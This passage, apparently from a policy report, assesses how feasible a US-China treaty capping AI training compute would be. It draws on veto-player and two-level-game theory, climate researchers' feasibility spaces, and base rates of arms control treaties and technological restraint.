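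Green, a critic, pointed out that the government experts who supplied the inputs were also right about 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that, according to Feder, the model got the outcome exactly right in about 60 percent of cases and the experts only half as often. If so, the model makes forecasts more precise, but the experts already know the general direction. That is not very reassuring for an AI treaty, because people disagree about the direction, and few outside experts can say with confidence how much China's leaders care about a compute cap.

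The results on European Union decisions are mixed. The political scientist Christopher Achen found that the weighted average did at least as well as more complex models, including Bueno de Mesquita's original one. On nine issues with complete data, the newer model had a median error of 7.7 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the weighted average and 18.5 percent for the original model. But when Bueno de Mesquita gave every actor the same middling resolve score, the newer model's median error rose to between 10 and 16 percent, and its mean error rose from about 9 to 22 percent. The good result therefore depended on experts' estimates of resolve, and nine issues is a very small sample.

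Outsiders have also had trouble checking the original model. Scholz and colleagues, who worked for the Australian defence department's research organisation, note that Bueno de Mesquita never published the code, which a former firm owns, or described how to collect the data from experts. They rebuilt the model from scattered papers and largely matched the car example, but got wildly different results for another published case. Changing one arbitrary setting also changed some governments' predicted relationships entirely. (Versions of the newer model are available online, so others can at least experiment with it.)

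Bueno de Mesquita expects the models to do worse when actors trade concessions across issues. The American and Chinese governments might well exchange AI limits for concessions on tariffs or Taiwan, and a model of the cap alone would leave out such a trade.

### Counting vetoes

George Tsebelis's book *Veto Players* (2002) focuses on actors who can stop a change outright, whereas scores and weighted averages treat power as a matter of degree. A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed for a policy to change. Change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart, because there are fewer alternatives that all of them prefer to the status quo.

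Suppose that AI limits run from 0 (none) to 100 (a complete halt) and the present level is 10. Suppose also that each veto player accepts any limit at least as close to its ideal as the present one. An American president whose ideal is 40 would accept anything from 10 to 70, and Chinese leaders whose ideal is 30 would accept anything from 10 to 50. If the senator who completes the two-thirds majority has an ideal of 15, that senator would accept only limits from 10 to 20, so the strictest possible treaty would set the limit at 20. Adding a veto player with an ideal of 25 would change nothing, because that player would accept everything between 10 and 20. Adding one with an ideal of 5 would rule out any tightening.

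Feasibility can change suddenly. If an accident moved the senator's ideal from 15 to 30, the same arithmetic would raise the strictest acceptable treaty from 20 to 50, even if nobody else changed their mind.

Veto players also protect a policy once it exists, since they can block its repeal. A proposal that faces many veto players might therefore be unlikely to be adopted but likely to last if it is. This protection is weaker for American treaties, because presidents need the Senate's consent to join a treaty but have left treaties without it, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

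### Negotiating abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Each leader bargains with foreign counterparts and, at home, with legislators, agencies and interest groups. Those domestic groups have to accept or reject the agreement as it stands, because any amendment reopens the talks with the other state. A country's "win-set", in Putnam's terms, is the set of agreements its domestic groups would accept. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that one capital or the other rejected for domestic reasons.

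Putnam uses "ratification" broadly, for any domestic decision that an agreement needs to work. If a government promises the IMF an austerity programme and the labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has in effect failed. The process doesn't have to be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty.

Putnam also distinguishes between a government that chooses to break its promise and one that cannot keep it because ratification failed at home. The second, which Putnam calls involuntary defection, matters for AI because inspections would not prevent it. In the mid-1980s the German government doubted American promises to cut the budget deficit because it feared that President Reagan could not keep them, rather than because it distrusted his intentions.

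### Who would have to accept an AI treaty?

For a binding treaty that caps training compute, the two tools give roughly this picture.

| Actor | Formal veto? | Other ways to obstruct |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Yes | Withdrawing later |
| US Senate | Yes, if more than a third of those voting are opposed | Delay, or conditions that reopen the talks |
| China's leadership | Yes | Refusing access to inspectors |
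| Leading AI companies | No | Lobbying senators, withholding technical help |
| Chip-making states | Only if the treaty requires them to join | Supplying states outside the treaty |

The Senate rule is strict, but presidents can bargain for the votes they need. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that most senators cannot judge for themselves whether a rival will comply with an arms treaty, so they follow colleagues who specialise in defence and tend to be hawkish. A president those colleagues regard as soft on defence has to win their endorsement with concessions on other issues. Barack Obama won ratification of New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over an earlier treaty with the Soviet Union, until a series of crises made the required concessions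 too large.

In return for approving an AI treaty, senators might demand more money for military AI that stays under the cap, which would reduce the treaty's benefit. A president could avoid the two-thirds rule by choosing another kind of agreement, but Kreps and colleagues note that such agreements may still need majorities in Congress to implement them. A cap on private companies would very probably need those majorities.

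In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally decides on ratification, but it is very unlikely to defy the Communist Party's leaders, so they are the main veto players. Putnam's broader sense of ratification still applies, because the army, ministries and technology companies could resist inspections or carry them out badly. Outsiders know much less about these groups than about American senators, so the Chinese win-set is harder to estimate.

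AI companies have no formal veto in either country, but they could still make a treaty unworkable, since governments would probably need their engineers to design the monitoring. Taiwan, the Netherlands and other chip-making states may have a veto, depending on the treaty's text. A treaty that only limits training runs in the United States and China could start without them. One that tracks every advanced chip from the factory onwards would need their agreement, so campaigners who add chip controls to make a cap more effective also add veto players.

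### Sorting players by whether they want a pause

People also do this kind of analysis informally. In an online exchange about a global pause, one participant divided the players into three groups, using names from game theory. Players in a "stag hunt" want to pause as long as the others do. Players in a "prisoner's dilemma" would prefer a general pause to none, but would be tempted to cheat. Players in a "deadlock" don't want a pause at all. (How rival states' incentives fit such games is a large subject in itself.)

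The participant argued that a pause is trivial if everyone is in the first group and knows it. If some are in the second, the problem is a technical one of preventing secret violations. Anyone in the third has to be offered something else in return. The participant guessed that the American government was in the third group and the AI companies in the second or third, and had no idea about China.

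This is a good first question to ask about any actor, because it distinguishes those who don't want a pause from those who don't trust the others to keep one. Better inspections would help persuade a government that fears cheating, but not one that wants to win the race. The participant also recognised that the groups have no sharp boundaries, and that someone who strongly wants a pause will spend more to get it.

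But the sorting leaves out who has a veto and what kind of pause is being proposed. Another participant replied that a ban on new, more capable systems might do little visible economic damage if people could keep using existing models. The same company or voter could be in the third group for a total stop and in the first for a narrower ban. The second participant also cared more about which way opinion was moving than about its current level, and a single sorting can't show that movement.

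Treating each government as one player also understates how hard it is to reach an agreement that both sides want. The American president and China's leaders could both want a pause, and know that about each other, but 34 senators could still block the treaty.

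## How do climate researchers measure whether an unprecedented change can happen?

Actor maps and bargaining models depend on someone's judgement of what each player wants and how hard it will push. Climate researchers also have to assess changes that no country has made before, and they have developed methods that rely more on what countries have done.

### Affordable on paper

Researchers developed these methods because they were dissatisfied with computer models called integrated assessment models. These simulate the energy system, land use and the economy together to find the cheapest way to keep warming below a target, such as 1.5°C. Each run produces a pathway, a schedule of how much coal, wind power and so on each region uses decade by decade. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, has collected more than 1,200 pathways.

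A pathway counts as infeasible in such a model only if no solution satisfies the model's assumptions, which mostly leave out voters, coal miners and parliaments. Many pathways therefore looked affordable but politically unrealistic. Some observers called even a 2°C limit a fantasy, while Christiana Figueres, a former head of the UN climate secretariat, suggested that limiting warming to 1.5°C depended largely on political will.

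The energy researchers Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, describe how the pathways came to seem more realistic than they were. Governments set a target, modellers produced pathways that met it, and people then cited the pathways as evidence that the target was feasible. Many of these pathways relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air with technologies that hardly anyone had used commercially. In a 2026 interview, Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures*, Jewell still describes climate policy as resting on scenarios in which technologies grow as fast as people need them to. (A detailed draft of an AI treaty can mislead readers in the same way, since it shows that the parts fit together but not that any government would sign it.)

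### Costs and the capacity to bear them

In an earlier paper, *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020), Jewell and Cherp break the problem into three questions taken from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith: feasibility of what, feasibility when and where, and feasibility for whom. "Ending coal power by 2050" is specific enough to compare with experience in particular countries, whereas "keeping warming below 1.5°C" is too vague to assess.

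For each action, Jewell and Cherp compare the costs for the people who would have to act with those people's capacity to bear them. The costs include lost votes and jobs as well as money. Capacity includes national wealth and a government's ability to carry a policy through against powerful interests. They think other writers pay too much attention to benefits and motivation, and so confuse what is desirable with what is feasible.

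Their main example is the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members pledge to stop using coal power unless they capture its emissions. More than 50 countries, cities and states joined in 2017. The members mostly had power plants over 35 years old, got less than 20 percent of their electricity from coal, and had high incomes and relatively transparent governments. Their pledges would prevent less than 1 percent of the emissions expected from the world's existing coal plants. China, by contrast, had almost half the world's coal power. It got about 70 percent of its electricity from coal, and its plants were 12 years old on average.

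A ban on superintelligence could attract members in the same way. States with no frontier developers could join while giving up almost nothing, so a long list of signatories would be weak evidence of what the American or Chinese government would accept.

Motivation can sometimes make up for low capacity. Countries that built nuclear power plants have mostly had stable politics and economies worth more than $50 billion a year. Pakistan, with an economy of $13 billion, built one soon after a violent change of regime because it feared India's nuclear weapons programme. Jewell and Cherp consider such cases rare. But fear of a rival's weapons is closer to the politics of AI than most motives in energy policy are, so a strategist might give this exception more weight than Jewell and Cherp do.

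### How to build a feasibility space

A feasibility space is a chart of past cases on which researchers can also place a proposed change. Jewell and Cherp set out five steps in their 2023 paper:

1. Define the target case, meaning the proposed change, with its scale, place and date.
2. Choose reference cases, which are past changes that involved similar causes.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the cases in a common unit, usually relative to the size of the system that changed.
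4. Plot the reference cases by how much changed and by the features of their context that affect this.
5. Plot the target case on the same chart, then adjust for anything special about it.

The second step involves a trade-off between relevance and number, because close matches are more relevant but there are fewer of them. Some researchers have compared electric vehicles with diesel engines, which is a fairly close match, while others have compared hydrogen production with nuclear weapons and high-speed railways.

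The steps combine two approaches that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues distinguished. Taking the outside view means judging from the record of similar cases, and taking the inside view means judging from the details of the case at hand. Most of the steps use the outside view, and the final adjustment uses the inside view.

Jewell and Cherp treat an assessment's readers much as Lawford-Smith treats the agent. They assume the readers are free to choose and count everyone else as a constraint. For example, one American study was written for policymakers, so it took the resistance of businesses and households to carbon prices as given. It found that the highest price people would tolerate was about a hundredth of the cost of the damage carbon does, so it advised policymakers to use other measures as well.

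### How fast can coal decline?

Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, applied the method to electricity. They searched records from 1960 to 2018 for ten-year periods in which 105 countries, five world regions or the whole world used less coal, oil or gas to generate power. They measured each decline as follows:

rate = fall in electricity from the fuel over ten years ÷ total electricity supply

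The rate is therefore the fall in the fuel's use as a share of all electricity, not as a share of the fuel's earlier use. Coal power in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by a third between 2008 and 2018, a drop equal to 11 percent of the group's electricity.

They found 147 declines of more than 5 percent, including recent pledges. They focused on the 43 in systems that supply over 100 terawatt-hours a year, roughly what Norway uses, because declines in very small countries are a poor guide to whole continents. The table compares some of these declines with those the 1.5°C pathways require. "Overshoot" means letting warming pass 1.5°C and bringing it back down later.

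| Case | Decade | Fall, as a share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Coal in Britain | 2007–2017 | 30% |
| Coal in the United States | 2008–2018 | 19% |
| Coal in the OECD | 2008–2018 | 11% |
| Oil in the world | 1977–1987 | 5% |
| **Required:** coal in the OECD | 2020–2030 | 18% (median) |
| **Required:** coal in Asia, high overshoot | 2020–2030 | 19% (median) |
| **Required:** coal in Asia, little or no overshoot | 2020–2030 | 31% (median) |

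Britain nearly matched the 31 percent that Asia would need, but under easier conditions. Asia's electricity system is more than 20 times larger than Britain's, and British demand for electricity was falling, whereas Asian demand grows by a median of 27 percent over the decade in the pathways. The OECD is closer to Asia in size, but its coal plants were 31 years old on average when its decline began, while Asia's averaged 12 years in 2020.

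Coal is harder to replace in a large electricity system because the system contains more kinds of power plant, more regions and more political interests, and the same pressure rarely affects all of them at once. Growing demand adds to the difficulty, since new power stations have to cover the growth as well as replace the coal.

Vinichenko and colleagues therefore plotted the declines against growth in demand, taking account of system size, and divided the chart into four zones:

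- Zone A has many precedents, in systems of all sizes.
- Zone B has a few, all in systems below 600 terawatt-hours. In nearly all of them, another fossil fuel or nuclear power replaced the declining fuel.
- Zone C has none.
- Zone D has only declines that followed the economic collapse of the Soviet Union.

Of the 35 pathways with little or no overshoot, 23 require a zone C decline in Asian coal, and six require a zone B decline. The other six start in zone A because they assume a worldwide carbon tax from 2020, which governments never introduced. They too move into zone B in the 2030s.

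Vinichenko and colleagues conclude that such a decline would require mechanisms that go far beyond past experience or current pledges, not that it is impossible. They are more hopeful about the OECD, because some large members have already managed faster declines than the group as a whole. This result is more useful than a yes or no because it shows which part of the plan most needs a special explanation.

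### Scoring several kinds of obstacle

Other researchers score whole pathways against a list of possible obstacles. Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues (2021), in *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, used five dimensions. They dropped a sixth from the IPCC's 2018 list, ecological effects, because they thought it concerned whether a pathway is desirable. They then chose 24 indicators and set two thresholds for most of them, as in these examples:

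| Dimension | Example of an indicator, per decade | Medium concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysical | Energy from biomass | 300 exajoules | 600 exajoules |
| Technological | Rise in wind's share of electricity | 10 points | 20 points |
| Economic | Loss of GDP compared with no climate policy | 5% | 10% |
| Socio-cultural | Fall in total energy demand | 10% | 20% |

The institutional dimension has a single indicator, which combines the quality of a region's government with how fast the pathway cuts the region's emissions. Concern is high if the region scores below 0.6 on a governance index and its emissions per person fall by more than 20 percent in a decade. In general, according to IIASA, an Austrian research institute where several of the framework's developers work, low concern means that the literature documents such a change, medium concern means that one could plausibly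 extrapolate to it, and high concern means that it is unprecedented and speculative.

Brutschin and colleagues found that institutional feasibility was by far the greatest concern across the 1.5°C pathways in the IPCC's 2018 report. Many pathways required rapid emissions cuts in regions whose governments seemed unlikely to manage them, especially in Asia, the former Soviet Union, the Middle East and Africa. Almost no pathway exceeded geophysical limits, and the technological scores were mostly reassuring. They also found that delaying action by ten years raised overall concern.

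The IPCC also appraised feasibility in its 2022 report, using the same framework of five dimensions and graded concerns (Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2022, *Mitigation pathways compatible with long-term goals*). Jewell and Cherp notice, however, that for individual measures, such as solar power or electric vehicles, the IPCC has moved from assessing whether they are feasible to listing what would help or hinder them. They suspect that researchers who work closely with governments find it awkward to tell them that a target is out of reach.

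The modellers have since adopted simpler checks of their own. The IAM Consortium's *Feasibility Concern* criteria, updated in 2026, flag a scenario if its next five years differ greatly from announced projects and market forecasts, or if its growth rates from 2035 are out of line with general expectations. These checks will flag an unplanned nuclear building boom, but they are less useful for judging a political decision, which can come without years of announced construction.

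### How far to trust the thresholds

The choice of thresholds rests heavily on judgement. Brutschin and colleagues say they derived most of theirs from their own analyses, and they based the limits for GDP losses on an analogy with government spending during the COVID-19 pandemic. They provide an interactive online tool for trying other values, and report that stricter thresholds do not change the overall pattern. But the finding that institutions are the main obstacle depends on one indicator, and the socio-cultural scores are weak because many models produce little data on behaviour.

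Combining the scores is also difficult. Brutschin and colleagues use the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, to limit how far good scores can make up for bad ones. This works when high numbers are good. But if low, medium and high concern count as 1, 2 and 3, the geometric mean lets good scores make up for bad ones more than an ordinary average does. A pathway that scores 1, 1, 1 and 3 has an ordinary average of 1.5 but a geometric mean of only 1.3. For an AI treaty, either average would also hide a veto, as the PRINCE total does, so a strategist would learn more from the worst score.

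Jewell and Cherp doubt that anyone can apply such scores consistently to very different options. They cite an IPCC-related assessment in which public acceptance was a barrier to electric vehicles but not to solar power, though nobody had measured acceptance the same way for both.

Feasibility spaces avoid some of this because they use observed outcomes, but critics object that the future will differ from the past, just as solar panels became cheaper than early forecasters predicted. Jewell and Cherp reply that falling costs and strong policies also shaped the past, and often met resistance that cancelled them out. Anyone who expects a different result needs to explain why the resistance will be weaker next time. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't address changes that nobody has seriously attempted. No large country tried to quit coal quickly to protect the climate in the 1970s, so the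 record shows little about what would have happened if one had.

The record could also understate what governments can do in a crisis. It already includes some crises, since many of the fastest declines in oil use followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. Researchers who studied hydrogen separated technologies that countries built in an emergency from those that spread in ordinary conditions, because the two groups grow at different rates early on. A chart with urgency as an axis is better than one that ignores it, but it can't cover an emergency worse than any on record.

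Sevekari, Brown and colleagues (2025) argue in *Justice can and should become a part of feasibility assessments* that assessments rarely consider justice, and that this omission may undermine a policy's eventual success. In the strategist's formula, an unfair policy could have a low q, the chance of lasting, even if governments adopt it. A compute cap that permanently preserved two countries' lead might have this problem.

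### Possible axes for limits on AI

A feasibility space for a compute cap could use most of the same axes as the coal study. The choices below are only a first sketch.

| Axis | Measure for coal | Possible measure for a compute cap | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the change | Fall in the fuel as a share of all electricity | Gap between the cap and the largest training run developers would otherwise carry out | Planned and secret training runs |
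| Size of the system | Total electricity supply | Number of states and companies that have to comply | Which measure of size best predicts failure |
| Pressure to continue | Growth in demand | Expected profits and military advantage | What each government thinks it would give up |
| Substitutes | Gas, nuclear or renewable power | Existing models and specialised AI | How much of the lost benefit these would replace |
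| Capacity | Quality of government | Ability to track chips and inspect data centres | Tests of inspection under realistic conditions |
| Urgency | Oil crises | Leaders' fear of an AI catastrophe | A scale that also fits past cases |

Depth is the easiest to illustrate. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have required cutting even the computation used for DeepSeek-R1 by 75 percent. But FLOP is a less stable unit than the terawatt-hour, because improving algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of computation can achieve.

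Size is harder to interpret. Frontier AI involves enormous sums, but a few companies and two governments control most of it. AI may count as a small system if large systems change slowly because they contain many different interests, but it is a very large one if the reason is that more money is at stake.

The biggest gap for AI is in the reference cases. Coal researchers have annual statistics for more than a hundred countries. For AI, somebody would have to collect past attempts to limit valuable technologies, including the failures, and score them all on the same axes. Proposals that governments quietly dropped are much easier to miss than successful treaties, which leave texts and secretariats.

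With so few cases, an empty part of the chart would be weak evidence that a change is infeasible. Suppose that six attempts resembled a proposed cap and all of them failed. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success, that chance could still have been as high as 39 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 5 percent would take about 60 attempts, all of them failures.

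## How often have states accepted sweeping limits on themselves?

An outside view of an AI treaty requires a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. The set of cases chosen for comparison is called the reference class. For sweeping international limits, this choice matters more than the arithmetic. Depending on the class, the record suggests either that states usually succeed once they try or that they have never done anything of the kind.

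### Four classes to choose from

The broadest class is all treaties, of which more than 250,000 exist, according to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Governments evidently find it easy to make treaties, but most treaties require little of anyone. The total also leaves out proposals that failed, so it can't be used to work out how often proposals succeed.

Arms control is a closer match, and researchers have recorded some of its failures. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, lists the agreements that were proposed after 1945, whether or not they took effect. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, looks at negotiations instead, and at how uncertainty affects them. A proposal that the other side ignores is a failure in a list of proposals but never gets into a list of negotiations, so the same history looks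 more successful if the count starts when talks do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call arms control "exceedingly rare" because they have a much bigger denominator in mind, namely all the rivalries in which both sides paid for weapons that a deal could have spared them. (They mainly blame the risk that inspections reveal too much to an enemy.)

For a deal between the two leading AI powers, the most relevant arms treaties are probably those between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed eight that limited their nuclear missiles, warheads or missile defences: SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, SALT II in 1979, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, START I in 1991, START II in 1993, the Moscow Treaty in 2002 and New START in 2010. Six took effect, all except SALT II and START II. Presidents Carter and Reagan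 both agreed to respect SALT II's limits anyway (Budlong, 2021, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*).

Bans on a technology before anyone deploys it are harder to count, because deciding which cases belong on the list takes judgement. States agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit (1967) and off the seabed (1971), and in 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before armies had fielded them widely. They failed to agree on treaties against radiological weapons (which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion), weapons in space more generally, and human reproductive cloning, on which the UN adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. That makes three successes in six attempts. Including the 1977 treaty against military weather control would make it four in seven, but the United States had already seeded clouds over Vietnam before that treaty.

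None of those bans closed down an industry, though, and none covered a technology with as many uses as AI. If a precedent has to match frontier AI in these respects, there are no successful precedents.

The last class is permanent bodies with the power to inspect great powers' own facilities. There have been about four serious attempts:

- the American plan of 1946 for an international atomic authority, which failed;
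- the inspectorate for chemical weapons, which has operated since 1997;
- an inspectorate for biological weapons, which the United States rejected in 2001;
- an inspectorate for nuclear tests, whose treaty is still not in force.

The IAEA could count as a fifth attempt and a second success, but in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states it inspects only what those states offer. If we count only plans in which the body would also run the dangerous technology, as MAGIC would, the 1946 plan is the only attempt on the list.

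### One estimate, step by step

Suppose the question is whether a US-China compute cap with inspections will be in force by the end of 2030, four years from now. The same record can produce two quite different answers, depending on whether one counts attempts or years:

success per attempt = successes ÷ attempts

yearly rate = successes ÷ years at risk

chance within t years = 1 − e^(−yearly rate × t)

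"Years at risk" are the years in which a success could have happened. For inspection bodies, one of four attempts succeeded, a rate of 25 percent per attempt. That is also one success in the 80 years since 1946, or 0.0125 per year. At that yearly rate, the probability of at least one success over four years is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5 percent.

| Reference class | Successes | Attempts | Success per attempt | Years at risk | Chance within four years |
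|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow | 6 | 8 | 75% | 57 (since talks began in 1969) | 34% |
| Bans before deployment | 3 | 6 | 50% | 80 | 14% |
| Bodies that inspect great powers | 1 | 4 | 25% | 80 | 5% |
| Bans on a general-purpose technology that companies already sell | 0 | Few or none | Unknown | 80 | Anywhere from 0 to 14% |

The top of the range in the bottom row is the yearly rate at which there would be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no success in 80 years.

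The per-attempt figure applies only when governments seriously try, while the yearly figure includes the years in which nobody did. Until the United States or China proposes a draft, the yearly figure is closer to p, the chance of adoption. The two figures can also be consistent. If there were a 20 percent chance that serious talks on a cap start in time, and a 25 percent chance that such talks succeed, the chance of adoption would again be 5 percent.

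Small changes to the list of cases change these numbers a lot. Counting the IAEA as a success nearly doubles the four-year figure for inspection bodies, to about 10 percent. The 75 percent figure for nuclear limits is based only on signed treaties, so it leaves out talks that collapsed. In the late 1970s American and Soviet negotiators also discussed anti-satellite weapons, naval forces in the Indian Ocean and arms sales, but reached no treaty on any of them. Adding those three failures lowers the success rate to 6 in 11, or about 55 percent.

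The agreements also came in clusters, so a constant yearly rate describes them poorly. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, notes that many arms controllers regard 1988 to 1998 as a golden era, when agreements on nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons came close together. None of the eight nuclear treaties took effect between 1973 and 1987, so the average rate would have been too optimistic for most of that period. A better estimate would depend on whether US-China relations in the late 2020s look more like US-Soviet relations in 1979 or in 1988.

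### How long the limits lasted

None of the six nuclear treaties that took effect is still in force. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, after each had lasted about 30 years. The others expired or were replaced, and the last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. The median lifetime was 15 years. This record is encouraging for q, the chance that an adopted measure lasts, if a cap has to hold for ten years, but much less so for a halt that might need to last several decades.

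Budlong compared the design of arms control agreements and found that they lasted longest if at least one nuclear-armed state belonged, which is mildly good news for a treaty between great powers. Surprisingly, agreements without a verification regime also tended to last. One possible reason is that states have little reason to leave a treaty if no one can check whether they comply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification regime, has been in force since 1975, and for much of that time the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in breach of it. Budlong studied how long agreements lasted and makes no claim about compliance, so these results are weak evidence for leaving inspections out of an AI treaty.

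A pause that is meant to end has little precedent. Finke looked through major arms and environmental treaties for conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse, and found none. The treaties mostly specify how a dissatisfied state can leave.

### Years from proposal to law

In the table below, each starting date is the year a government first proposed something recognisably like the final treaty. Some of these dates are debatable by a few years.

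| Treaty | First proposed | Signed | In force | Years from proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | 1954 | 1963 | 1963 | 9 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 12 |
| ABM Treaty | 1967 | 1972 | 1972 | 5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1972 | 1975 | 7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1993 | 1997 | 29 |
| INF Treaty | 1981 | 1987 | 1988 | 7 |
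| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 1983 | 1987 | 1989 | 6 |
| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2 |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | 1954 | 1996 | Not yet | 72 so far |

The median is seven years. Only New START took less than four, and it replaced an expiring treaty whose definitions and inspection routines the negotiators could reuse. The list also gives too optimistic a picture, because almost all the treaties on it were completed.

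Agreeing on a text usually took most of the time. After that, the partial test ban took effect in about two months and the INF Treaty in about six. Ratification is slower when a treaty needs many members. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* gives the example of a protocol against the illicit tobacco trade that governments adopted in 2012 but that came into force only in 2018. A cap that starts with two or three states would avoid most of that delay, but having it in force by 2030 would still be unusually fast.

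### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A treaty can take effect and change nothing. The largest attempt to measure this is a study that Steven Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the co-author Mathieu Poirier says that the team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine. Together these covered 53 treaties. (The Earth.Org article *Lessons for COP30* refers to an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is how many treaties exist.)

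The team put the results on a common scale and averaged them by policy area. Treaties on trade and finance had consistently positive effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit because they expect few consequences for breaking them.

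Other research supports the exception for trade. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and concludes that the World Trade Organization increases trade on average, though the estimates vary widely and some are negative.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. This would count against proposals that begin with transparency measures, as the MIRI researchers' does, but the evidence on enforcement is very thin. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the sample had 20 treaties on trade and finance, five on the environment and 28 on everything else. Nine of the trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, along with two of the environmental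 treaties, but none of the other 28 did. The finding about enforcement outside trade and finance therefore rests on two environmental treaties, and the sample contains no security treaty with enforcement.

Studies that measured effects from signing found the largest ones. Effects measured from ratification were much smaller, and Hoffman reports no effect from entry into force. Hoffman attributes this pattern to socialisation, in which governments absorb new norms while they negotiate. Another possible explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change.

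That problem, selection bias, affects the whole literature. States choose which treaties to join, so members may behave differently from non-members for reasons unrelated to the treaty. In an earlier dispute about this, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that the problem is real but argue that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, so finding that willing states sign first does not show that signing has no further effect.

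Selection can also hide a treaty's success. If nearly every state joins, the few that stay out are unusual and make a poor comparison group. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and the non-members include India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons. It is hard to estimate statistically how many of the 191 would have built them without the treaty. An average effect near zero across treaties can also include a very large success, such as the Montreal Protocol, which *Lessons for COP30* credits with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

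A more basic limitation for judging a US-China cap is that the study covers only treaties among more than two countries, which leaves out the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. Its results are more relevant to a worldwide agreement negotiated through the UN, and discouraging for one. Treaties from large forums tended to have weaker effects than those from small ones, perhaps because negotiators water down a text until everyone can accept it.

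### Restraint without a treaty

States also give up technologies without signing anything. Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, has compiled a long list of technologies that somebody had reason to pursue but delayed, abandoned or never built. Several of them are weapons:

- States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them.
- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, although the attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.
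- Nuclear-powered aircraft fell victim to their cost and to worries about crashes.
- The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, stayed on the drawing board.

There are also civilian cases. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, a planned national computer network. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. This suggests that even a vague legal threat can delay a technology.

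Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. If Maas's range is right, another 21 to 28 programmes, or about 70 percent of the total, stopped short of a bomb. These are the most impressive cases, because states knew after 1945 that the weapon worked and was worth having. Still, the range includes programmes that governments only considered, and a government can give up a study much more easily than a reactor. Some of the states, such as South Korea and Taiwan, also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Neither the United States nor China has a stronger ally that could offer equivalent protection if it accepted limits on AI.

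### How many cases are missing?

Maas argues that any list of cases in which states held back from a technology is probably too short. People remember dangerous new weapons and failed arms talks, but projects that nobody built get little mention, if anyone recorded them at all. Even when records survive, historians may see that a state dropped a technology and wrongly assume that it was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. Maas concludes that the outside view should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint than the familiar cases do.

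The error could be large. Suppose governments considered 100 technologies, built 60 and dropped 40. If historians knew about all 60 that were built but only 10 of the 40 that were dropped, they would find restraint in 10 of 70 cases, or 14 percent, when the true figure is 40 percent.

But the missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Officials tend to drop projects early when they look expensive or useless, and projects dropped early leave few traces. Suppose that only four of the 40 dropped technologies were tempting, and that historians know about all four because the fights over them were long and public. If all 60 technologies that governments built were tempting too, the rate of restraint for tempting technologies is 4 in 64, or about 6 percent. The missing cases don't change this lower rate, which is the relevant one for AI.

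Maas was looking for cases of restraint, so the list has no matching set of technologies that governments pursued. It shows that states sometimes hold back, and suggests why, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

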